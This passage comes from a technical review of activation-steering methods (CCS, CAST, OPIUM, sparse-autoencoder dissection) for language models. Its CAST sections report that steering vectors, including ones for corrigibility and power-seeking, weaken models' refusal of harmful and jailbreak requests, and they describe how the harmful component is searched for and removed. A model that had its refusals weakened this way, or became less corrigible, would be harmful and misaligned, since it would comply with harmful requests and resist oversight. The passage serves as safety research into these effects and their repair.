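| Unfiltered, balanced examples | – | 0.565 |
| Unfiltered, skewed examples | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| CCS, skewed examples | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Oracle, skewed examples | 0 | 0.583 |

The filter reduced the topic's share of the vector's squared length from 72% to 0.5%, and recovered about 86% of the difference in score between the unfiltered vector and the oracle. This is strong evidence that CCS can remove a large confound without requiring it to be specified. The score was still 12% below CCS's score with balanced examples, even though almost none of the topic direction remained. Examples from a single topic may represent the concept less well.

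The test covers ten concepts but only one kind of confound, topic, which favors the filter. Topics vary from example to example in every concept, so the scatter of the other concepts' examples gives the filter plenty of information about topic. Nobody has tested the filter on a confound planted only in the target concept's examples.

### Twelve comparisons

Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other activation methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The targets were concepts from AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Wu and colleagues designed the AxBench score as the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying on the topic of the instruction, and fluency, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The personality and emotion scores measure how strongly the text expresses the target,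 at the best steering strength that keeps fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85 out of 100. The TruthfulQA score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones.

CCS beat the other activation methods in all twelve combinations of model and domain. The table shows the Gemma results for CCS and the three strongest competitors. PCA here keeps the target's own main directions of variation, and Linear-AcT learns to shift and rescale each coordinate of the activations at several layers.

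| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench (0–2) | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| CAA | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| CCS, fixed k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned for each target | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

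The largest gains were on AxBench, where CCS scored 48–70% higher than the next-best activation method. The smallest gain was on personality with Llama, where CCS scored 83.1 and Linear-AcT scored 82.9.

Some of the advantage comes from tuning. The researchers chose k and r separately for each target by cross-validation, then picked the strength with the best score. For CAA, they tuned only the strength. With only ten test instructions per AxBench concept, trying many more settings will turn up some that look good by luck. The version with fixed k and r is a fairer comparison, and it still won in ten of the twelve cases, though its AxBench scores were 0.14–0.19 lower than those of the tuned version.

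The penalty on other concepts isn't always needed. Cross-validation picked r = 0 for 15 of the 186 target-model combinations on AxBench, personality and emotion, including 5 of the 21 emotion cases. With r = 0, the filter ignores the other concepts' scatter and keeps the directions along which the target's examples lie farthest from the grand mean, so it can't be removing a direction on the grounds that other concepts share it.

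Prompting still scored highest on AxBench in all three models, at 0.97 to 1.05. The prompt was a single short instruction to incorporate the concept throughout the response. Wu and colleagues had also found that prompting outperformed every steering method they tested. For truthfulness, personality and emotion, CCS outperformed the prompt in all three models, though a more carefully written prompt might have done better.

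### What centering contributes

CCS measures the target from the grand mean and then filters the result. Xenos and colleagues tested these two changes to the usual method separately on AxBench. Filtering added 0.28–0.36 points to the ordinary difference-in-means vector and 0.17–0.19 points to the grand-mean vector. By subtraction, centering on the grand mean must have added very roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points before any filtering, about as much as the filter did.

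Subtracting a common mean is an older idea. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model's activations are all offset from zero in roughly the same direction, so the average activation for any set of texts consists largely of this offset. When they looked up the words most closely associated with the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, they got the same list for all three, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean activation of a general sample of text, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted" and "mystical" and the sports vector "victorious". On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, steering with the centered vector at one layer of GPT-J raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, though it didn't help at every layer.

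Difference-in-means already cancels a constant offset, so the grand mean's advantage must come from something else, possibly the way AxBench is built. Different models write its positive and negative examples. All concepts share one set of negative examples (70% prose, 15% code and 15% math), while the positive examples are in whichever genre suits the concept. Suppose the style of the model that writes the positive examples adds 1 unit along some direction to each of them. Subtracting the mean of the negative examples leaves the whole unit in the steering vector. The grand mean of fifty concepts and one negative set contains 50/51 of a unit, so subtracting it instead leaves only about 0.02.

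This would also explain how the score depends on the number of other concepts. With the negative set alone, the grand mean lies halfway between the two averages, and δ has the same direction as the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Adding five concepts would reduce the leftover style from a half to a seventh, and adding ten would reduce it to a twelfth. In the experiment, the first five to ten concepts produced most of the improvement. The average score was 0.811 with ten concepts and 0.814 with twenty, then declined with fifty. More concepts also improve the estimate of S̄, so centering is probably only part of the reason.

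### Stronger expression and the quality of the text

Twenty-three people rated 296 responses on the AxBench scales without knowing which method had produced them. Their average scores ranked the five methods in the same order as the AI judge's. CCS scored 1.01 with both the people and the judge, and Linear-AcT, the next best, scored 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other. The human study didn't include prompting.

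Human raters also found the CCS response less relevant than the unsteered one on 41% of the instructions, and less fluent on 33%. They and the judge agreed poorly on fluency, with a rank correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 on the other two scales. This is partly because people gave 77% of the responses full marks for fluency, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Much of CCS's lead on AxBench depends on accepting some loss of quality. With no minimum for quality, CCS scored 404% above the unsteered models on average, and Linear-AcT scored 198% above them. With a minimum rating of 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and relevance, the gains were 184% and 138% on the 32 concepts where every method could meet it. At 1.6, only 11 concepts remained, and CCS was barely ahead of PCA, 91% to 87%. The emotion results were more robust, since CCS's lead grew as the minimum rose.

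In 20-turn conversations, CCS held up better than the other steering methods. With Qwen, the share of replies that were at least partly on concept and fluent fell from 93% at the start to 80% at the end under CCS, from 36% to 10% under CAA, and from 91% to 71% under a system prompt. Replies under the system prompt all stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept, whereas replies under CCS kept expressing the concept but became less fluent.

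### No test of general capability

The paper and its appendices contain no general capability benchmark such as MMLU, GSM8K or a coding test. The researchers did use TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark, but truthfulness was the behavior they were trying to increase. The experiments therefore show that filtering gives a better trade-off between expressing a concept and writing fluent, relevant text, but not whether it preserves the model's knowledge or reasoning.

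The relevance rating can't fill this gap, because the judge is instructed to check only whether a response is on the right topic. One test question gives four quarterly percentages of a company's profits and asks for the total. When CCS was used to steer toward accountability, the response explained the percentages in terms of "the accountability of each quarter's actions" and got full marks for relevance and fluency.

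There is reason to expect CCS to reduce capability somewhat. Its best strengths on AxBench were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, so the added vector was usually more than half as long as the activation. Raj found that text prediction got worse as the steering vector got longer relative to the activation, and measured side effects with vectors only 20% as long as the activation. Filtering may well make a vector of a given length less harmful, but a long filtered vector could still do more damage than a shorter unfiltered one.

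Yang and colleagues make the same complaint about AxBench, which checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency. Their SteerScope suite covers more abilities, but they didn't test CCS with it. Doing so would be an obvious next step, preferably at steering strengths where CCS and difference-in-means express the concept equally well.

### Nuisance and task-general components in practice

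Better examples should remove a nuisance component, but a task-general component would remain even if the examples were perfectly balanced. The topic in the planted experiment is a nuisance, because the researchers put it into the vector through their choice of examples. CCS removes a direction of either kind if the other concepts vary enough along it. But the other concepts in these experiments included fishing, dog training and anger. If arithmetic depends on a direction along which texts about fishing and dogs hardly vary, the filter would have little effect on it. One could add arithmetic and translation problems as further classes, then check whether the filtered vector does less harm to those tasks.

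Even a small nuisance component can cause failures under strong steering. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models toward using analogies and found that the steering vector contained part of the direction that promotes the word "Imagine". At strengths above 2, the model often only repeated that word. Projecting out the word's direction shortened the vector by only 1–5% but reduced these failures by 75–92%. At the usual strengths of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned vectors performed about equally well.

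A large component can be easier to remove, but the benefit of removing it is harder to interpret. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built a direction from negative to positive emotions in two small Qwen models. They then projected out the main direction of variation in emotionally neutral text, which accounted for over 99% of the variance. At equal length, the cleaned vector shifted the models' judgments of sentiment roughly 3.5 to 8 times as much as the original. Most of the original vector's length probably lay along the removed direction, where it had little effect on sentiment. If so, lengthening the original vector would have produced the same shift, and cleaning is an improvement only if the removed part also does harm. Khan and colleagues didn't test the vectors on unrelated tasks. Cleaning also didn't consistently help classifiers detect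 sentiment from the activations. On tweets, accuracy for the smaller model fell from 88.7% to 88.0%.

For reasoning, choosing better examples helped much more than projecting out unwanted directions. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered a small reasoning model away from excessive reflection on math problems. The existing method SEAL finds reflective paragraphs by looking for words such as "wait" and contrasts them with ordinary ones. Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model ten times just before each of 541 such paragraphs and kept only the 36 where it reflected again at least eight times. They also tried to remove the content of the questions from the steering vector. They ran 100 questions through the model without answers, found the four main directions along which its activations varied, and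 projected these out.

| Vector | Accuracy on 500 math problems |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% |
| SEAL | 42.6% |
| SEAL with content projected out | 44.2% |
| Stable paragraphs only | 49.6% |
| Stable paragraphs with content projected out | 50.4% |

(These figures are low because the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens. With 4,096, SEAL reached 73.4% and the full method 78.4%.) Selecting stable paragraphs added 7.0 points, and projection added only 0.8 more, or four problems out of 500. That could easily be chance, since the scores of five vectors built from random selections of 36 paragraphs differed by more than 0.8 points.

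The small effect makes sense because SEAL contrasts paragraphs from the same solution, so most of the question's content should cancel in the subtraction, leaving little to project out. Zhuang and colleagues showed that their four directions carry information about the branch of mathematics, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the steering vector's contamination lies in those directions.

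Removing what several vectors have in common is no more reliable. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied four emotion vectors in a speech model and found that steering toward three of the emotions gave much the same result. A single direction accounted for 61–64% of the vectors' total squared length at the layers tested, but partly removing it separated only one of those three emotions.

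*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, provides the clearest case of what looks like a task-general component. The researchers built a separate vector for each of several kinds of mistake and found that 88% of each vector lay along one axis that separates wrong answers from right ones. Steering with this shared part lowered performance by 12.1 points, which they attribute to an overlap with directions the model needs for the task. Using more varied medical topics wouldn't remove this axis, because it comes from contrasting wrong answers with right ones. Projecting it out would leave only about an eighth of each vector, and even the complete vectors had no reliable effect on the mistakes they were meant to correct.

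## Finding the harmful component from its effects: the CAST experiments

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) presents Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST), where "ablation" means projecting out. CAST starts with one side effect of steering, a greater tendency to carry out harmful requests, and searches for the direction whose removal from the steering vector undoes this effect. DecodeShare and CCS instead choose directions by how activations vary, and only later tests show whether removing those directions helps.

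### The safety cost of steering

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but steering can weaken this habit even when the steering vector seems unrelated to refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested CAA vectors for a range of traits in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the rate of harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Even a formatting vector can interfere with refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering toward JSON, a data format, moved more than half of the harmful prompts into the region of activation space where harmless prompts normally lie.

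Li and colleagues compared their steering vectors with the standard refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. In the setting with the clearest effects, a vector's cosine similarity with this direction correlated with its effect on harmful compliance at between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models. However, projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vectors reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11–25%, depending on the model.

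They offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, and later layers may cause what remains of the vector to suppress refusal again. Simple geometry could also explain why overlap with the refusal direction predicts the harm well but removing that direction repairs little of it. Suppose every steering vector affects refusal through a single axis, and overlaps the standard refusal direction only because that direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the axis. The overlap would then predict the effect perfectly, but projecting out the refusal direction would remove only 0.45², or about 20%, of it.

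### How CAST chooses a direction

CAST projects one direction r, of length 1, out of the steering vector v and restores the original length:

v* = c(v − r(rᵀv)), with c chosen so that ‖v*‖ = ‖v‖.

The search needs a measure of refusal that changes smoothly as r changes. Li and Kasneci use the probabilities of a short list R of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". For two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q, they define

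D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)], summed over the tokens s in R.

On harmful requests, p comes from the unsteered model and q from the model steered with v*. The search tries to minimize the safety loss, which is the average of D over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answers. If the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and steering lowers it to 0.3, that token adds 0.42 to D. If steering raises it to 0.8, the token subtracts 0.17. The loss can therefore keep falling after refusal has returned to its normal level, so the search favors making the model refuse more than it did before steering.

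Two constraints limit this. On prompts about the intended behavior, outputs under v* must stay close to those under v, with a KL divergence of at most 0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model. On harmless requests, v* must not make refusal tokens more likely than they are in the unsteered model, again as measured by D.

Li and Kasneci enforce the constraints with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the direction and the penalties for breaking the constraints in turn:

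1. Start with a random direction r and a penalty weight for each constraint.
2. Project r out of v, restore the length, and measure the safety loss and both constraints on a batch of prompts.
3. Add to the safety loss each constraint's excess over its limit, multiplied by its penalty weight. Change r slightly to reduce the total, then rescale r to length 1.
4. Raise the weight of any constraint that v* violates. Lower the weight of any constraint that it satisfies, but never below zero.
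5. Repeat until the values settle.

This saves the researchers from guessing how heavily to weight the three goals for each vector. It may not find the best direction, because the problem can have many local solutions. The search takes about 90 minutes on a single GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Results on three models

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness (here, confidence in being a capable language model). The table gives rates of harmful compliance at steering strength 1, averaged over the three behaviors and seven test conditions, most of which used jailbreak prompts. The last column shows how much of the steering effect CAST preserved, based on an AI judge's scores for free-text answers.

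| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | CAST | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

Removing the standard refusal direction, which was already known, undid 13% of the increase on the smaller Qwen model, 45% on the larger one and 15% on Llama. CAST, which learns a direction from its effects, undid 93% on Llama and more than the whole increase on both Qwen models.

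The result held well beyond the training conditions. Li and Kasneci trained with strengths of ±0.5 (±0.25 for the larger Qwen model) and tested up to ±1.5. They report that, averaged over behaviors, the cleaned vectors never raised harmful compliance by more than 4.6 points in any test condition. For corrigibility alone, the cleaned vector raised Llama's harmful compliance by as much as 12.5 points at strength 1.5, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector in the same condition.

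The figures for the preserved effect can also be misleading, because they are averages of ratios, and a ratio can be huge when the original effect is tiny. In an additional test on sycophancy, the original vector moved the judge's score by only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the cleaned one by 0.226. The ratio is 480%, but both effects are negligible. For the three main behaviors, a multiple-choice test supports the claim that the effect survives, because the cleaned vectors did at most one percentage point worse than the originals.

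The models refused ordinary harmless instructions about as often as before. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, CAST raised Llama's refusal rate by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector. This mostly reversed a drop that steering had caused, and no vector left the rate more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

### Removing a direction can add another

Because CAST restores the vector's length, it can change the vector in more ways than the word "removal" suggests. On the earlier map, a steering vector that points 5 units due east is (5, 0). Projecting out the southeast direction (0.6, −0.8) leaves (3.2, 2.4), and restoring the length gives (4, 3). The "cleaned" vector now has a northward component of 3 units, although the original had none.

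The same method can produce any vector of the original length that lies less than 90° from v. To reach a target w, one projects out the part of v perpendicular to w. CAST therefore searches among all those vectors, so its success doesn't prove that v contained a distinct harmful component.

Harmful compliance on the Qwen models also fell below the unsteered level. If CAST had only removed a part that weakens refusal, we would expect compliance to return only to that level. Comparing opposite strengths, as in the earlier MMLU test, helps explain this. Averaged over the three behaviors on the smaller Qwen model, the original vectors changed harmful compliance by +10.5 points at strength 1 and −7.6 at strength −1. These changes combine an effect of about 9 points that reverses with the direction of steering and one of about 1.4 points that doesn't.

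For the cleaned vectors, the changes were −8.8 and about −15 points. The reversible effect shrank from 9 points to about 3, as it should when a harmful component is removed. But a new effect of about −12 points appeared regardless of sign, so the cleaned vectors make this model comply less with harmful requests whether one steers toward the behavior or away from it.

This probably comes from the curvature of the model's response. Li and Kasneci trained with positive and negative strengths together, so a simple push toward refusal would have helped at one strength and hurt at the other, for no net gain. Curvature can help at both. So CAST seems to have removed most of the harmful first-order component in this model, but much of its advantage in the table comes from something it added.

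The experiments include no random control to show how unusual this is. One option would be to turn v by the same angle as CAST does, but toward a random direction. This would be fairer than projecting out a random direction, which would be too weak a comparison because it would hardly change v.

### One removed direction against several

Since refusal seems to involve several directions, Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight at once. They used the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B at strength 1. The figures in the table are changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points except for the behavior score.

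| Directions removed | Harmful compliance | Behavior score (0–10) | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Removing two directions more than halved the intended effect. Li and Kasneci conclude that larger subspaces overlap with the intended behavior. Similarly, choosing too large a shared rank in JIVE moves private variation into the shared part.

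That explanation can't be right, because the number of directions removed makes no difference when cleaning a single vector v. Let S be the subspace to remove and p the part of v that lies in S. Removing S gives v − p. Removing only the direction of p also gives v − p, because the rest of v is perpendicular to p. CAST can therefore reach exactly the same results with one direction as with eight.

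The differences in the table must come from where each search happened to stop. This also explains why the effect recovered with four and eight directions instead of falling further. On a vector for concise answers, the number of directions hardly mattered. Harmful compliance fell 10.3 to 12.3 points below the unsteered level, and the answers stayed about equally short. We can't tell from either experiment how many dimensions the harmful component has. That would require removing the same subspace from many steering vectors, because different vectors can have different parts in it.

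### How separable the components are

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. One of their own experiments shows why this needs qualifying. They cleaned the corrigibility vector for Llama with and without the two constraints:

| Version | Harmful compliance | Behavior score | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
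| CAST | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Without the harmless-request constraint | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| Without the effect constraint | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Both constraints are necessary, because without them the search found a vector that made the model refuse half of the harmless requests too and reversed the intended behavior. Li and Kasneci acknowledge that the harmful component is "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusal.

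Still, most of the harm can be removed with little loss of the steering effect. With a very strict limit on changes to that effect, the power-seeking vector for Qwen2.5 14B kept 93% of its effect on the behavior score, while harmful compliance fell from 9.9 points above the unsteered level to 2.7 points below it. Loosening the limit tenfold lowered harmful compliance by only another 1.3 points and left just 40% of the effect on the behavior score.

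It isn't very surprising that a better vector exists. To first order, some vector has the same effect on the behavior and no effect on refusal unless the gradients of the two scores lie along the same line, which is very unlikely in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. It is less clear whether such a vector can also work on many different prompts, at a normal length and without new side effects. CAST's results on unfamiliar test conditions are encouraging because they address part of this question.

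*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi et al., 2026) tests a similar idea without removing a direction. It adjusts the whole steering vector while keeping its length fixed, so that activations at a later layer match those of the model steered with the original vector on harmless prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmful prompts. For corrigibility on Qwen2.5 7B, the original vector raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. With the adjusted vector, harmful compliance was between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on the layer matched. In the same paper, projecting out the standard refusal direction didn't fully restore safety on this model.

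Their method worked much less well when the intended effect and the side effect were closely related. They started with a vector that makes the same model refuse more. It cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also reduced full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. The adjusted vector restored those answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose back to 27.5%, so only about a quarter of the safety gain remained. On Llama, the adjusted vector kept half the safety gain and recovered less than half of the lost answers. Weighting the two goals differently might have balanced them better. But the result agrees with Goyal and Daumé's finding on over-refusal, that side effects on behavior close to the target were hard to avoid.

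### What the learned directions have in common

CAST learns a new direction for each steering vector, and comparing these directions can test whether the vectors share a harmful component. Within each model, the cosines between the directions learned for different behaviors ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, all far above chance. The directions for corrigibility and self-awareness were the most similar, while the one for power-seeking tended to be less similar to the others.

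But the direction that CAST removes always lies in the plane of the original and cleaned vectors, so it partly depends on the original's direction. Two similar steering vectors would therefore tend to produce similar learned directions even if they shared no mechanism of harm. The cosines between the original vectors would be a better baseline.

In a more informative test on Qwen2.5 7B, Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for the three behaviors and projected the average out of a sycophancy vector not used in the training. This cut the vector's increase in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7. A search designed for the sycophancy vector itself lowered harmful compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

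This is the best evidence in the CAST experiments for a shared harmful component. The average direction was fixed before the test, so the search couldn't tailor it to the new vector, and removing it still undid more than half of the damage. However, the result comes from only one vector in one model. The test also can't show whether the intended effect survived, because the original vector barely made the model more sycophantic.

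### General capability

CAST optimizes for refusal, so its success doesn't imply that it repairs other kinds of damage. Li and Kasneci checked this on MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA (factual questions) and IFEval (following precise instructions), for every model and behavior at strengths of 1 and −1. Averaged over all 72 comparisons, the cleaned and original vectors did equally well, though some comparisons favored the cleaned vector and others the original. For example, steering Qwen2.5 7B away from self-awareness raised its IFEval score by 0.6 points with the original vector but lowered it by 4.6 with the cleaned one.

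CAST leaves the existing loss of capability almost unchanged. On Llama, the original vectors lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.1 points on average, and the cleaned ones lowered it by 5.7. The component that weakens refusal evidently does not cause the loss in arithmetic, or at least not most of it. This counts against the idea that a single task-general component causes all the side effects of steering. It also means that protecting arithmetic requires including it in the search, which would be easy to try by adding a third constraint that keeps the model's answers to math problems close to its unsteered answers. Testing on the wider range of behaviors in *SteeringSafety* could then show whether protecting a few abilities moves the damage to others.

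## Breaking one steering vector into named concepts with sparse dictionaries

Neither DecodeShare nor CAST puts a name to what it removes. If a researcher could read a steering vector as a list of concepts, such as informal language, medical terms and the answer letter "A", it would be easier to decide which ones to keep. A sparse autoencoder might provide such a list. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h in two steps:

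f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns h into a list f of thousands of numbers. The function σ sets most of them to zero and keeps the rest positive. The decoder multiplies each number by its own fixed direction (a column of W_dec), then adds the results and the bias b_dec to approximate h. Researchers call these directions features and usually name each one after the texts on which its number is high.

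### Why encoding the vector directly fails

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explained in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why feeding a steering vector v to an autoencoder already trained on ordinary activations gives misleading results. They built a CAA vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders. The two strongest features had values of 95.0 and 36.3. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were strongest, with values of 89.1 and 35.9, so the steering vector had contributed only about 6 of the 95.0.

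The rest came from the encoder's bias. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the strongest feature, regardless of the text, and the encoder has learned a bias of about 86 to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another to get v removes this constant component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Scaling v to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because no multiple of v contains the missing component.

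Mayne and colleagues consider negative coefficients a more fundamental problem. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, so they should have negative coefficients in v, but the autoencoder can only give them zero. Worse, a missing negative coefficient can reappear as a positive one on another feature. In one case, a feature was strong on the negative prompts, and a second feature, rarely active on either set, had a cosine of −0.82 with it. The autoencoder wrongly represented v as containing the second feature because v pointed away from the first.

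Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding each example before subtracting. Let e be the autoencoder's error on an activation, and use a bar for an average over the positive or negative examples. Then

v = W_dec(f̄₊ − f̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋).

The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, the decoder's bias cancels, and the coefficients can be negative. But the last term is not expressed in named concepts, and it may be large compared with v because v is much shorter than a typical activation.

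Several later methods avoid passing the steering vector v through the dictionary's encoder. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) averages each feature's value over texts that show the behavior and over neutral texts, then builds a direction from the few features whose averages differ most. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) solves for the best coefficients on a few decoder directions and allows negative coefficients. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) finds a vector's relevant features by optimization. The 2024 failure therefore applies to encoding v rather than to dictionaries in general.

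Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoder features make good steering vectors. Wu and colleagues found on AxBench that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform them. Performance depends heavily on which features are chosen. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that many of the top-ranked features captured punctuation and similar details. Steering with only the most relevant feature beat the mean difference on math benchmarks and matched it at following instructions.

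### Cleaning a vector with an existing dictionary

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used feature descriptions to remove noise from CAA vectors for five behaviors in Llama 3 8B. They built each vector from only 50 pairs of examples and listed the features that were stronger in the positive examples. A language model then used each feature's description to classify it as relevant to the behavior or as noise. On average, it classified 104 features as noise and 7.6 as relevant. When the behavior was preferring immediate rewards, the relevant features concerned urgency and temptation, while the noise included features for numbers and expressions of gratitude.

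Subtracting the noise raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%. Adding relevant features that the 50 pairs had missed raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. Each of the five behaviors had 50 test questions, so subtraction alone gained nine successes out of 250. The team also tuned the amounts to subtract and add for each behavior, which could explain such a small gain. If anything, these results suggest that the missing features lowered the success rate more than the noise did.

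The subtraction is also inexact. Wang and colleagues weight each noise feature by its average value on the positive examples, not by the difference between its averages on the positive and negative examples. If a feature averages 10 on the positive examples and 9 on the negative ones, v contains one unit of it, but the noise vector gives it a weight proportional to 10. Subtracting that vector can easily push the model away from a feature that v barely contained.

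Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, amplify the useful features instead. They rank features by how well they separate the positive and negative examples, multiply the values of the top k by a factor m between 10 and 100, and rebuild every activation before averaging. Because they add the autoencoder's error back, the new difference-in-means vector is exactly

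v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δⱼdⱼ,

where the sum runs over the chosen features, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and Δⱼ is the difference between its average values on the two sets. The method calls this denoising, but nothing leaves the vector. The unwanted parts only become smaller relative to the rest.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the net share of prompts on which steering produced the desired behavior from 19.0% to 25.7%, averaged over six concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 9% to 10%. Zhao and colleagues considered 35 combinations of k and m for Llama, with only 50 test prompts per concept, so some of the gain on Llama may be luck. They also amplified the features outside the top k. This usually made steering worse, which supports their choice of features, but in some cases it made little difference. Apart from success, Zhao and colleagues measured only whether the answers stayed on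 topic, and Wang and colleagues only how repetitive the text was. A feature for numbers that may be noise in a vector for impatience could well matter for arithmetic, so without tests of such abilities we don't know whether either method reduces the loss of capability.

### Steering Vector Dissection

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a new, very small autoencoder for each contrast. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, has four steps:

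1. **Pair.** Record the activation of every token in the positive and negative responses. For each positive activation, find the negative one in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity, and subtract it.
2. **Train.** Train an autoencoder with 16 features on these differences, with about four active at a time.
3. **Name.** Steer the model with each feature's direction on ten ordinary instructions, and have a language model describe how the responses changed.
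4. **Filter.** Keep directions that are relevant to the positive dataset, match their descriptions on new instructions, and don't duplicate one another, according to several language-model judges.

Pairing is meant to cancel out the token's identity. If the word "cell" appears in a medical answer and in an ordinary one, subtracting one activation from the other should leave mostly the difference in context.

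Training on differences addresses both problems that Mayne and colleagues found. Differences are now the autoencoder's normal input, and a concept that is stronger on the negative side can have its own feature pointing the other way. The decoder has no bias, so every reconstructed difference is a sum of the 16 directions with nonnegative coefficients. The encoder still has a bias, so the test with a vector of zeros is worth repeating.

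The researchers tried two contrasts. One compared answers to biomedical research questions from PubMedQA with answers to the general instructions in Alpaca, and the other compared very unsafe answers with safe ones from PKU-SafeRLHF. They sampled 8,192 examples from each side and used 80% for training. They tested each contrast at layers halfway and three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for eight cases in all.

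For the medical contrast, the directions at Qwen's deeper layer concerned cell signaling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research findings, and disease. Other directions were much narrower, such as one in Llama that mostly made the model use the word "patients".

The researchers also built an ordinary difference-in-means vector from all the token activations, rescaled it to the typical length of the training differences, and passed it through the autoencoder. The reconstruction's average cosine similarity with the original was 0.96, so only about 8% of the original's squared length lay outside the reconstruction's direction. Between 9 and 14 of the 16 features were active. But only 36 of the 128 directions in the eight cases passed the filter, so a good reconstruction doesn't mean that most of the vector has a name.

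### How consistent and distinct the parts are

Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether a direction has one clear meaning by steering with it on 128 new instructions. For each response, a judge named the most prominent concept that steering had added. A second model turned these names into vectors, and the consistency score is their average cosine similarity. A direction scores high if it adds the same concept, such as "cell signaling", to every response.

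The table compares the difference-in-means vector (here called the averaged vector) with three sets of directions that passed the same filter. The number that passed is in parentheses. The random differences come from 16 pairs in the training data. The last column shows results with SVD in place of the autoencoder.

| Contrast | Model and depth | Averaged vector | Autoencoder | Random differences | SVD |
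|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen, 50% | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Medical | Qwen, 75% | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Medical | Llama, 50% | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
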